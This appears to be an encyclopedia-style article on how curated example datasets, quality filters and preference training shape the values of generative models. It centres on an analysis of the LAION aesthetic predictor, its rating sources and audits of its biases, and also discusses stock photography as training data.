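# Curated example datasets as a source of values in generative models

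## How chosen examples shape what a generative model makes

A generative model, such as an image generator or a chatbot, is a computer program, nearly always a neural network, that produces new images, text or other data after training on a large collection of existing items. Developers usually pick out some of the collection as good, such as stock photographs, pictures with high scores for beauty, Wikipedia articles or expert-written answers, and train the model to produce more like it. Such a set is called an exemplar dataset, and an item labeled as the wanted kind is a positive example. What the model makes can reflect some of the tastes and opinions of the people who assembled the set.

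### What a model learns from a collection

Imagine every possible picture of a given size, each with a number for how likely it is to turn up in the collection. That assignment of probabilities is the data distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the method behind many image generators, defines a generative model as a network that learns an approximation to this distribution from a finite sample. Drawing from the network then resembles drawing from the data. The usual training objective is maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network's parameters φ to make this quantity as large as possible:

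average of log p_φ(x) over the training items x

Here p_φ(x) is the probability of item x under the model. Maximising the average amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which measures how much the two distributions differ. A model that gives zero probability to anything in the data incurs an infinite loss, so training pushes the model to cover everything in the collection, in roughly the proportions found there. If a tenth of the pictures are watercolours, then about a tenth of an ideal model's output will be watercolours when nobody asks for a style. Much the same holds with prompts, so from pictures captioned "a house", the model learns the mix of houses they show. A language model works through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text's probability is the product of the probabilities at each step.

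Changing the mix of training data changes a model's output, and developers have good reasons to change the mix. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, the web archive from which many language models take their text, held around 250 billion pages in late 2023. Much of it is boilerplate, stray code, pornography and hate speech. Even the rest contains errors that a model should not repeat as often as people do. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should contain some record of the misconception but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Similarly, a coding assistant has to recognise common programming mistakes but should not make them as often as human programmers do.

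Training happens in stages. The first and by far the largest produces a base model, whose output follows the broad mix of its data. The later stages, called post-training, usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on demonstrations (a prompt paired with an answer to imitate) or, for image models, on hand-picked pictures. The model is then trained on preference data, which are pairs or rankings of outputs that show which ones raters judged better. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares ten technical reports on image generators from April 2025 to April 2026 and finds nearly the same sequence in all of them: pre-training, a continued stage on tighter data, SFT, then reinforcement learning against a reward. In the fine-tuning pipelines it describes, the data shrink from more than 100 million images to between 100,000 and a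 million expert-curated ones, and that small final set has an outsized effect on what users notice.

### Four routes from example to output

The bluntest way to act on a model is to remove data before training. A scorer assigns each item x a number s(x), the developer sets a threshold t, and everything below it goes. If p is the distribution of the raw data, the model trains on

q(x) ∝ p(x) where s(x) ≥ t, and q(x) = 0 elsewhere

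The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The surviving items keep their relative proportions, and their probabilities scale up to sum to one. Albalak and colleagues describe all data selection this way, as a utility function that gives each item a number and a mechanism that turns the number into a selection decision.

Suppose a developer has a million pictures, 90% in style A and 10% in style B. If 2% of the A pictures and 0.2% of the B pictures pass the threshold, 18,000 pictures in style A and 200 in style B remain. Style B has fallen from 10% of the collection to about 1.1%, although the filter has no rule about style and also removed nearly all of the A pictures. The shift depends on the ratio of the two pass rates. Style A passes at ten times the rate of style B, so the ratio of A to B pictures rises from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1.

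When the threshold is strict, a modest difference in average score is enough to produce pass rates that far apart and nearly eliminate B. If the scores within each style follow bell curves of equal width, B's average only has to be about 0.8 standard deviations below A's. With the same curves and a lax threshold that keeps half of A, about a fifth of B would pass, and B would still make up more than 4% of the result.

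Developers normally use strict thresholds late in training. In *Mage-Flow* (2026), an image generator, the minimum score from an aesthetic predictor (a model that estimates how much people would like a picture) rises from 4.5 at the lowest resolution to 5.5, then 6.0, and finally 6.5 for fine-tuning. The LAION aesthetic predictor is the best-known model of this type. Some developers now use a general-purpose AI model instead. For *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a vision-language model graded each image on composition, colour, lighting and artistic expression. Its developers first dropped images with missing text or a poor match to the prompt, then kept only those in the top 70% for aesthetics. Less than half of each of the two photograph collections remained after the whole procedure.

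Where does the score come from? For text, the common answer is a quality classifier. Developers collect positive examples, such as Wikipedia articles or books, set them against a sample of ordinary web pages, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write out what an ideal classifier of this kind computes:

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

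HQ stands for the high-quality reference set and LQ for the ordinary web data. A page ten times as likely under the reference set as under the web data scores 10/11, or about 0.91. A page equally likely under both scores 0.5, however well written it is. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a page can rank higher either because it is more like the reference texts or because it is less like the rest of the web.

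Filtering training data more strictly to match a reference set can make a model worse at predicting the texts in that set, which the people who build such filters had mostly missed. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models (350 million parameters) on stricter and stricter selections, using several different reference sets. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose. Yet on every reference set except the science questions, the models eventually became worse at predicting the reference texts, and on two of the sets the strictest selections did worse than no filtering at all. By the same logic, a filter with Wikipedia as its reference lets through whatever most separates Wikipedia from the average page, which doesn't add up to a miniature Wikipedia. A model's leanings therefore can't be inferred directly from the reference set.

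Fine-tuning uses the chosen items themselves. Given a set D of prompts x with chosen answers y, the developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

average of log π_θ(y|x) over the pairs (x, y) in D

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. This is maximum likelihood again, on a much smaller and more select collection and from a different starting point, since the base model already covers the broad distribution. Rejected material appears nowhere in the formula. It loses ground anyway, because probabilities sum to one and whatever goes to the chosen answers has to come from somewhere. The set can carry quite specific demands. For *SeFi-Image* (2026) the developers fine-tuned on about 650,000 images, each of which had to have strong aesthetic quality, clear composition and a well-defined subject, which leaves little room for a cluttered or deliberately muddled picture.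 Wu and colleagues describe the typical result of pushing this stage further: sharper images, less variety and a more conventional look.

Preference data work through comparison. A rater sees two outputs for one prompt and marks the better. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which assigns an output a score r(x,y) such that the chance of one output beating another grows with the gap between their scores. They then train the generator to earn a high reward without straying far from a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. Rafailov and colleagues give the ideal solution:

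π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Each output's new probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model, π_ref, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The number β sets the penalty for departing from the reference model, so a smaller β lets the reward shift the probabilities further. If styles A and B again start at 90% and 10%, and raters' choices give A a reward one point higher than B, style B drops to about 4% of the output with β at 1, 1.5% at 0.5, and 0.2% at 0.25. The effect of a mild preference therefore depends on the developer's setting of β as well as on the raters' taste. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in the same paper, aims for the same solution by training directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. For pictures, the reward comes from image scorers that developers train on raters' choices.

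The four formulas are more closely related than they look. A filter is an extreme reward that gives zero to everything above the threshold and minus infinity to everything below it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that ordinary SFT is the case in which every chosen item has a reward of +1. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on outputs filtered by people ends up maximising the reward implicit in their selections. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), Wei, Xie and colleagues let users' taste shift in response to what they see. In their mathematical model, pure selection amplifies whatever advantage an item had at the start until that item dominates, unless developers mix in enough outside reference data. These theorems are about idealised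 loops, and real developers mix in other data, but the results show which way repeated selection pushes a model.

### Values, and why their source is hard to see

"Values" here refers to regularities in a model's output that amount to tastes in pictures, norms of good writing, or positions on contested questions. The word is a strong one for some of these, but a model can have values in this sense without holding them as a person does.

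Positions are the easiest to define. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) separates prompts that call for a judgement ("Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") from factual ones, such as a question about the current immigration rate. It classifies each answer to a judgement prompt as support, neutral or oppose. It then defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance over many prompts and answers. Tastes and writing norms have no such scale, but the same idea applies. If nine in ten pictures for the prompt "a house" show the same sunlit suburban villa, someone could count that regularity.

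The source of these regularities is easy to miss. Developers often publish the thresholds, but they describe the choice as quality control, and a reader looking for decisions about taste would not think to look there. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) lists its aesthetic scoring under the heading "Data Quality and Safety Filtering", between a detector for inappropriate images and a detector for watermarks. In *SeFi-Image*, a single filtering gate combines scores for aesthetics, composition and technical quality with one for political sensitivity. People disagree about visual appeal and political sensitivity, but both appear in the same table as watermarks, which are either present or not. *WeLM-Image* (2026) is more explicit, and describes its aesthetic scorer as a distillation of "our internal criteria" for appealing and trainable images, built from comparisons by people or by other models. This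 description shows that the criteria are the developers' own but does not specify them.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues made this complaint about text some years earlier, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They argued that developers treat quality filtering as neutral preparation, although it implies a judgement about which writing deserves to be in the corpus. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that "high-quality" has no settled definition for training data.

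Developers have good reasons to select their examples. Some selection is unavoidable, as Gururangan and colleagues accept, because nobody can collect a uniform random sample of all writing, and keeping everything on the web would favour whoever posts most. Most users want what selection gives them. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog rarely wants a blurred one with a watermark, even if that would represent the internet more faithfully. Developers also know that selection can reduce variety. HiDream's developers say their filter is meant to remove unattractive images while keeping a range of realistic, artistic and design-oriented styles.

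All of this seems right, but it defends selection in general better than it defends any particular selection. "Most users" does not mean all users, and some presumably liked the tenth of the collection in style B. Filtering for "quality" also doesn't guarantee better results, even by the developers' own measures. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) records an early test in which extra filters, including brightness, aspect ratio and a "natural" score, cut 1.18 billion image records to 513 million. The model trained on the filtered set was worse overall, and its score for rendering legible text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. A plausible-sounding standard had removed something the model needed, but the test can't identify which one because the filters were applied together.

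### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have used three approaches to find out whether chosen examples are responsible for what a model produces, and some of the results are stronger evidence than others.

An audit tests the filter or scorer that selects the examples. The researcher runs it on data of known origin and measures what gets through. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher. An audit like this can show that a filter treats groups or styles unequally, but it does not measure how the filter affects a language model trained on the selected data, which Gururangan and colleagues left to future work.

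Provenance researchers try to find out who wrote the reference texts, who took the photographs, and who rated them and under what instructions. This can turn up a plausible source for a lean in the output, such as the shortage of women and rural people among Wikipedia's editors, but it doesn't by itself show that the source caused the lean. A skewed group of authors may still write text that leaves no skew in the model. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtered data need not resemble the reference set, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

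Only a controlled training comparison can show that the examples caused the outputs. The researcher trains two models that differ as little as possible except in the chosen data, then compares what they produce. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and another on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, the probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38 in the WildChat copy and by 0.01 in the Alpaca copy, whose probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. Since both copies started as the same model, the difference must come from the data. The comparison doesn't show which property of the data caused it, because the two sets also differ in subject matter and origin.

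Such comparisons take much less compute for some routes than for others. Testing demonstrations takes two fine-tuning runs from one base model. Testing whether an aesthetic threshold made style B less common requires training an image generator twice from scratch, once with the threshold and once without, and counting the styles in the outputs. Small models require less compute, but the results may not hold for large ones. Developers who do run such comparisons tend to measure accuracy, image fidelity and text rendering, as in the MOSS-Image test, but not the effect on taste.

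## The LAION aesthetic predictor and whose taste it learned

LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets and models for AI research. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded it in 2021. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, lists 5.86 billion images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. In August 2022 LAION announced its aesthetic predictor, along with subsets of LAION-5B selected by the score it predicted. One of these subsets was used to train the first version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. The ratings the predictor learned from are public, so outsiders can trace the raters' taste through to the pictures that passed the filter.

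### How the predictor works

The predictor doesn't take the picture itself as input. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, first turns the picture into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding, and pictures that would suit similar captions get similar embeddings. The predictor computes its score from those numbers. Its code, which survives in later projects as *aesthetic_scorer.py*, has five layers that bring the 768 numbers down to one. Most neural networks have a non-linear step between layers, which lets them learn rules such as "blur is good in a waterfall and bad in a portrait". This one has none, so the five layers collapse into a single weighted sum:

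s(x) = w · e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the embedding of picture x, w is a list of 768 weights and b is a constant. Each number in the embedding raises or lowers the score in proportion to its weight, whatever the other numbers are, so any sensitivity to context has to come from CLIP.

Training sets the weights so that the scores come close to the ratings, from 1 to 10, that people gave when asked how much they liked a picture (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). Schuhmann scored the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions and released overlapping subsets. About 1.2 billion images score 4.5 or more, 600 million score 5 or more, 12 million score 6 or more, and 625,000 score 6.5 or more. The lowest threshold removes about half of the images, and the highest leaves one in 3,800. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 cuts the number of images fifty-fold, so at the higher thresholds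 a small change in a picture's score can decide whether it stays.

The same score can mean different things in different versions of the predictor. Schuhmann trained the first version on about 5,000 ratings. By LAION's count, 43% of the images with English captions scored above 5 on that version, compared with about a quarter on the second. LAION looked at samples from the first version and judged it "pretty clear" that everything above 5 was good. The rest of this section is about the second version unless otherwise noted.

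Schuhmann says that the Stable Diffusion team, led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, trained the model's first version on the subset scoring 5 or more. Later uses of the predictor are less consistently documented. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that the developers of PixArt-Σ, an image generator from 2024, used it to curate an internal dataset. Other researchers fine-tune models on the 6.5 subset, or measure a generator by the share of its pictures that score above 6.5. The predictor is also part of IQA-PyTorch, a toolbox of image-quality measures, and a project that trains image models by reinforcement learning includes *aesthetic_scorer.py* in its reward code. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has become vaguer about its data, and doesn't say in its description of the 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large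 whether the predictor was involved.

### Three sets of ratings

To find out where the scores came from, Taylor and colleagues carried out a trace ethnography, reconstructing what people did from the documents they left behind. They used the announcement, the code and data repositories, and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains how he made the predictor. The video is unlisted on YouTube, and they found it only by searching LAION's Discord server. They found that the predictor had three sources.

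| Rating set | Images | Share of training images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA), 2012 | 255,530 | 60% | 210 | Members of a photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), 2022 | 146,372 | 34% | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos, 2022 | 26,730 | 6% | 1.5 | 18 LAION volunteers |

Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) took the photographs and votes in *AVA* from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and score one another's entries. The researchers valued these voters for their experience in judging photographs. The votes therefore record how hobbyists and professionals judged photographs between 2002 and 2012.

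SAC came from a Discord bot run by John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, that made pictures from users' prompts and collected ratings of the results. His description of the bot, *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, states that the aim was to steer generated images toward what people prefer. The fifty most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings, or roughly 3,000 each. Pressman warned users of the data that the participants were largely Western, educated and rich, and that most were open-source AI developers and enthusiasts. He expected their feedback to lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". The pictures came from early image generators, so one generation of models supplied good and bad examples for the next.

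Schuhmann added LAION-Logos so that the predictor would work better on pictures that contain text. He announced 15,000 logos, but the public file has about 26,700 rows. The file, *aesthetic logo ratings*, holds two scores from each rater, one for how professional a logo looks and one for how much the rater likes it. The same pseudonymous person rated every image in the first forty rows. Some entries are −1, which is off the scale and probably means the rater declined to score the image, but the averages include them as ratings. One logo with professionalism scores of 3, 5, −1 and −1 has an average of 1.5. It is unclear whether these averages were used to build the predictor, because Schuhmann says in the video that he can no longer find some of his code.

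The three sets differ far more in votes than in images. AVA has about 54 million votes. The other two sets together have about 215,000, or 0.4% of the total, but supply about 40% of the training images. Schuhmann put each set into the training data once, so a photograph with 200 votes counted about as much as a generated picture that one person had rated. The fifty most active SAC volunteers helped rate roughly 30% of the images the predictor learned from.

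Taylor and colleagues conclude that the raters were mainly English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, had similarly argued that the people who vote on such sites are mostly already interested in synthetic images. This is very likely right, although nobody surveyed either group. For the contest site, the inference is based on its language and on how few people outside western countries were online at the time.

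It is less clear that other raters would have scored the pictures differently. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, asked people from several regions to rate pictures of buildings and found no effect of region. Her samples were small, and buildings may divide people less than portraits or religious art do. Still, a narrow group of raters doesn't necessarily have unusual taste.

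### Contest themes and divided votes

The SAC and LAION-Logos volunteers judged each picture by itself, while voters on dpchallenge.com compare each photograph with the other entries in a contest. Each contest has a theme with a title, such as "Skyscape", and a short description. AVA draws on 1,447 of these contests. A 6 in one contest needn't mean the same as a 6 in another, but Schuhmann trained on all the scores as if they belonged to one scale.

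The theme does seem to affect scores. Murray and colleagues found that contest averages cluster around the middle of the scale, and that many of the lowest belong to gloomy or listless themes, such as "Despair" (4.79), "Fear" (4.80) and "Pain" (4.82). Taylor and colleagues infer that the predictor may confuse a picture's emotional tone with its quality. If so, it would give a good photograph of a frightened person a lower score because the subject is afraid.

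That is plausible, but the contest averages can't confirm it or rule it out. The contest with the lowest average, 4.75, was "At Rest", which is not a grim theme. Two of the five highest averages came from contests open only to previous prize winners, so the photographers' skill probably explains some of the difference between contests. Correcting every score for its contest's average would have removed that information. The wording of the question may matter less than the mixing of scales. Offerman got much the same results overall whether she asked people how aesthetic a picture of a building was, asked how much they liked it, or had them choose between pairs.

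Averaging also removed information about how much voters disagreed. A model trained to minimise squared error can learn only the mean of a picture's votes. Suppose everyone gives one picture a 7, while 40% of people give another a 10 and the rest give it a 3. The second picture averages 5.8 and falls below a threshold of 6.5, although far more people love it. AVA contains a real example, a photograph entered under the theme "Faceless" that averaged 5.46 with an unusually wide spread of votes. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. Murray and colleagues found that, among pictures with similar averages, those with widely spread votes were more often unconventional in technique or subject. Partly for this reason, they published the full distribution of votes for each photograph, which Schuhmann reduced to the average.

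Itävuori (2025), in *The Computational Approach To Aesthetics*, takes the criticism further, describing the predictor as a virtual connoisseur of median taste that favours middle-of-the-road pictures over divisive ones. The AVA votes support only part of this. Photographs with averages above 6.6 had a wider spread of votes than those near the middle of the scale, so the contest winners were not simply the pictures nobody objected to. But because votes are averaged, a divisive picture can score well only if its admirers rate it highly enough to offset the low votes of people who dislike it.

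### Choices made by eye

Schuhmann tried several designs. Some non-linear networks matched the human ratings slightly better, but he chose a linear model because the pictures it ranked highest in LAION-5B looked best in his "subjective view". In the video, he also gives his own taste as the reason for including each rating set once. He was open about relying on his taste, invited others to experiment with better models and larger rating sets, and asked for volunteers to reproduce the data preparation. As of January 2026, LAION had released no successor.

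Taylor and colleagues conclude from this that the predictor was designed to the taste of one white, western man, which seems a little too strong. Schuhmann was choosing among models he had trained on other people's ratings, and the errors of the leading candidates were close. He made the final choice by eye, but the weights still came from the contest voters' and Discord volunteers' ratings and from what CLIP encodes about a picture. Nobody has published the rejected models' rankings, which would show how much difference his choice made.

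Offerman tested how well the predictor matched other people's taste by comparing its scores with her participants' average ratings of twenty pictures of buildings. The predictor's scores accounted for 24% of the variation in the human ratings. Its scores all fell between 4.4 and 6.1, while people used more of the scale, so the two differed most on the pictures that people especially liked or disliked. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise estimate, and the predictor scored none of them high enough to pass a threshold of 6.5, so the test can't show how well it matches people's taste above that threshold.

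### What the audit found

Taylor and colleagues also audited the predictor on three collections: the 1.2 billion LAION images that score at least 4.5, 249,351 images of objects in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly western and modern art. Their main threshold was 6.5, which computer-vision researchers commonly use as a mark of high quality.

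The LAION images came with captions and web addresses. The 25 most common websites supply about 36% of the images that the predictor scored 4.5 or higher, but about 52% of those scored 6.5 or higher. Shops, stock-photo agencies and blog hosts dominate the larger set. In the smaller set, the top 25 also includes sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. So the highest-scoring images were often by working artists, who had not agreed to this use.

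To compare the captions, Taylor and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a term t it is

PMI(t) = log [ P(t and 6.5+) / (P(t) · P(6.5+)) ]

where P(t) is the share of captions that contain the term and P(6.5+) is the share of images that reach the threshold. This is the same as the logarithm of the term's pass rate divided by the overall pass rate. A PMI of zero means that images with the term pass as often as any others, and a negative one means that they pass less often. The terms for white and for Latino people both have a PMI of −0.95, which puts their pass rate at about 40% or 50% of the average, depending on the base of the logarithm.

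"Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms and appeared in the most captions in the top subset, 15,706. Captions that mention men or contain LGBTQ+ terms appeared less often than chance would predict. Only 102 captions in the top subset contain "gay", 20 "lesbian", 9 "transgender", 2 "bisexual" and none "non-binary". These counts are so low that a few captions could change the result. Among religious terms, those for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were over-represented, and those for Jews and Muslims were under-represented. Terms for Asian and African people had higher PMI than those for European, Caucasian or Latino people.

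These figures describe captions, which don't reliably show what is in the pictures. Taylor and colleagues point out that people seldom mention whiteness because they treat it as the default, so the low figure for Europeans may not apply to pictures of Europeans. The search for "white" also matches the colour, as in "a white horse", and such captions may well make up most of its 9,617 results. A caption containing "Buddhist" might describe a temple at sunrise. The figure for women is the most reliable, since the word nearly always refers to a person and the count is large.

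Only 177 images in the museum collection, or about one in 1,400, scored 6.5 or higher. They are 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and 4 other works. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, account for 55 of the 177. The table shows the results for most of the larger departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scoring 6 or more | Scoring 6.5 or more |
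|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
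| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 4.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the WikiArt collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or above. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. One of 762 Picassos reached 6.5, and no work by Andy Warhol or Salvador Dalí did, but 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard did. Both men painted French street scenes. If WikiArt files most of their pictures as cityscapes, they explain most of that genre's success, and without them cityscapes would reach 6.5 at about the same rate as landscapes.

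### Imperial, male and realist gazes

Taylor and colleagues interpret these results using ideas from art history and film theory. They argue that the predictor reproduces an imperial gaze (judging art by white, western standards), a male gaze (presenting women for the pleasure of a male viewer), and a realist gaze (valuing art for how closely it imitates the visible world).

The museum results are the main evidence for the imperial gaze. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian object reached a score of 6.5. But neither did any image from the medieval department or any of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images, which have the lowest median score in the museum. Taylor and colleagues include Greek and Roman art when they report the result but not when they discuss the imperial gaze.

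The departments that score well contain mostly paintings, prints and photographs, while those that score badly contain many pots, carvings, coins and textiles. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts is probably the fairest western comparison, and it had one success in 37,709. At that rate, the four departments that cover Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, Egypt, Islamic art and ancient West Asia would together have had about one success, so it is no surprise that they had none. At the lower threshold of 6, Islamic art passed more than three times as often as European sculpture and decorative arts.

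Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may be part of the explanation. On these numbers, that preference could explain nearly all of the result for the departments with no successes. Itävuori found a similar pattern in a LAION subset of eight million images. The subset included 354 images from the website of the Tate, the British national gallery, and all but one showed two-dimensional works. It seems to come from the first predictor, which was not trained on contest photographs. Only nine of the 125 artists were women, but Itävuori notes that the figures largely reflect what the Tate owns.

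The imperial reading still has some support. All 177 top images are by western or Japanese artists, even though the museum has many flat, figurative pictures by Chinese, Indian and Persian artists. Taylor and colleagues link the Japanese exception to the long western fascination with Japanese art. Subject could also explain it, since Hokusai and Hiroshige made many landscapes. Comparing Persian or Chinese paintings with European watercolours of similar subjects would test cultural bias much better than comparing departments, and is possible because the museum records each object's medium.

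The evidence for a male gaze is also mixed. The predictor does favour pictures whose captions mention women over those whose captions mention men, and this may come from the contest site, where four of the five AVA contests with the most votes per picture asked for nudes or lingerie. But a picture can get many votes without scoring highly. And on WikiArt, where the male gaze should be easiest to find, nude paintings were among the lowest-scoring genres. Only 3 of 1,923 reached 6.5, against 693 of 14,112 portraits. Perhaps photographs captioned "woman" are more often posed, carefully lit portraits, while those captioned "man" are more often news and sports pictures. Tests with edited faces are better suited than captions to separating the effect of the person's sex from that of the photograph's style.

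The realist reading has the most support. Landscapes, portraits and street scenes score high in all three collections, and abstract art scores low wherever it appears. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it would be more honest to call the predictor a measure of photorealism, and they link this to the photographs that make up most of its training set.

The pictures that score well seem to have a recognisable and conventionally attractive subject, whether or not they look like photographs, so "photorealism" doesn't quite describe them. Impressionist paintings had a median of 5.89, slightly above the 5.87 of paintings that WikiArt classes as Realism, and Japanese woodblock prints have flat colours and bold outlines. Dalí, who often painted impossible things with great precision, had a lower median than Picasso.

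A second team's results are also hard to reconcile with a preference for photorealism. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Baidu compared aesthetic scorers before using its own to clean the training data of an image generator. Baidu found that the LAION predictor gives disproportionately high scores to AI-generated pictures, anime and casual snapshots. The report illustrates this with only one anime picture and two snapshots, from a small set that the team selected. The team blames training data from AI-image communities. That explanation fits the first version of the predictor, which was trained only on such data, better than the second, whose training data was 60% contest photographs. Still, the SAC volunteers' taste for fantasy could have raised the scores of anime even as a minority influence.

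The two findings are compatible if the predictor gives high scores to several kinds of attractive figurative pictures. Museum art includes no anime and few snapshots, so the audit by Taylor and colleagues could not have revealed a preference for either.

Baidu's team also measured how well each scorer agreed with people, using 1,000 images that range from photographs to posters. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the LAION predictor reached 0.29, two newer scorers 0.43 and 0.45, and Baidu's own 0.74. The raters were mostly trained in art, design or photography, many at Chinese institutions, and each first had to pass an "aesthetic calibration test". The team screened raters because it had found that sensitivity to beauty varies widely between people and improves little with training. Baidu's scorer learned from ratings gathered by the same method. The gap between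 0.29 and 0.74 therefore shows that the two scorers reflect different groups of raters, but not which group has better taste.

### What reached Stable Diffusion

Taylor and colleagues didn't train an image generator, so they didn't measure how any of these preferences affected one. They also used a threshold of 6, while the developers of the first Stable Diffusion used a far looser threshold of 5. The audit's median scores give a rough idea of the looser filter's effect. On WikiArt, the median for abstract painting is 4.94, so a threshold of 5 would remove slightly more than half of it. The medians for portraits, landscapes and cityscapes are all close to 5.9, so most of those would stay. The amount of abstract art relative to those genres would fall by perhaps half. A threshold of 6 would remove all the abstract art but keep 40% of the portraits.

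The museum's collection would change more, because only European Paintings, Photographs, Drawings and Prints, and one small private collection have medians above 5. Every other department would lose more than half of its images. Most of the losses would be photographs of objects, from western and non-western cultures alike. A training set made from the remaining images would contain fewer vases and masks, and relatively more paintings of people and places. The effects are likely to be more severe for models fine-tuned on the 6.5 subset, because the audit's starkest results apply directly to their training data.

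## Stock photographs as the standard for an ordinary picture

LAION built its predictor to find attractive pictures, but many people ask image generators for something more ordinary, such as a family at dinner or an office meeting. Stock photographs, which are existing pictures that customers can license, are an obvious source of examples.

### Why stock pictures look alike

*The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI* (Wolff, 2025) traces the stock photography trade back to the 1920s. The first agencies sold outtakes, which were photographs shot for magazines that the magazines hadn't printed. In the 1980s and 1990s, photographers began to hire models and shoot pictures purely for licensing. Agencies also sell news and sports photographs, which record particular events, whereas commercial stock photographs are mostly meant to show generic scenes.

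A stock picture earns money each time somebody licenses it, so it can earn more if it suits many buyers. Malevé, in *Lost in Compression*, gives the example of construction workers, who could illustrate an insurance advertisement, a poster about public investment or an article on the retirement age. A readable company name or a famous skyline would put off some buyers. Plain white backgrounds were typical for a time because they make a figure easy to cut out and reuse. A miserable face also limits a picture's uses, which is probably why people in stock photographs smile so much.

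Photographers also copy what sells. Malevé draws on the photography scholar Paul Frosh, who described how photographers use past successes to predict what agencies will want, agencies predict what advertisers will want, and advertisers predict how consumers will react. Each prediction favours pictures similar to ones that have already succeeded.

The same pictures are useful for training image generators, which need images paired with text. Captions on the open web are often missing or wrong, but stock agencies have a reason to label pictures well, because customers can't buy a picture they can't find. Wolff explains that stock keywords cover the age, ethnicity and clothing of the people shown, as well as the mood or concept the picture represents. Commercial pictures also come with signed releases from the people photographed and from property owners. But a model that learns the word "success"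 from stock keywords learns it from scenes staged to illustrate success.

### How stock pictures get into models

Some developers simply took stock photographs from the web. In a 2023 complaint to a US court, Getty Images, one of the largest agencies, accused Stability AI of copying more than 12 million of its photographs, along with their captions. The number is Getty's allegation, but Malevé shows that a search of LAION's data turns up Getty pictures, some from Getty's site and others from sites that had copied them.

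The complaint also includes a generated picture of two footballers with a distorted Getty watermark. This is unusually direct evidence that the model learned from Getty's previews, because it could hardly have learned the mark anywhere else. It doesn't show how much the previews influenced the rest of the picture, or the many pictures without a watermark. If all 12 million photographs were in the 600-million-image subset used for the first Stable Diffusion, they would make up 2% of it. LAION also includes many images from other stock agencies, which would raise the total share of stock photographs.

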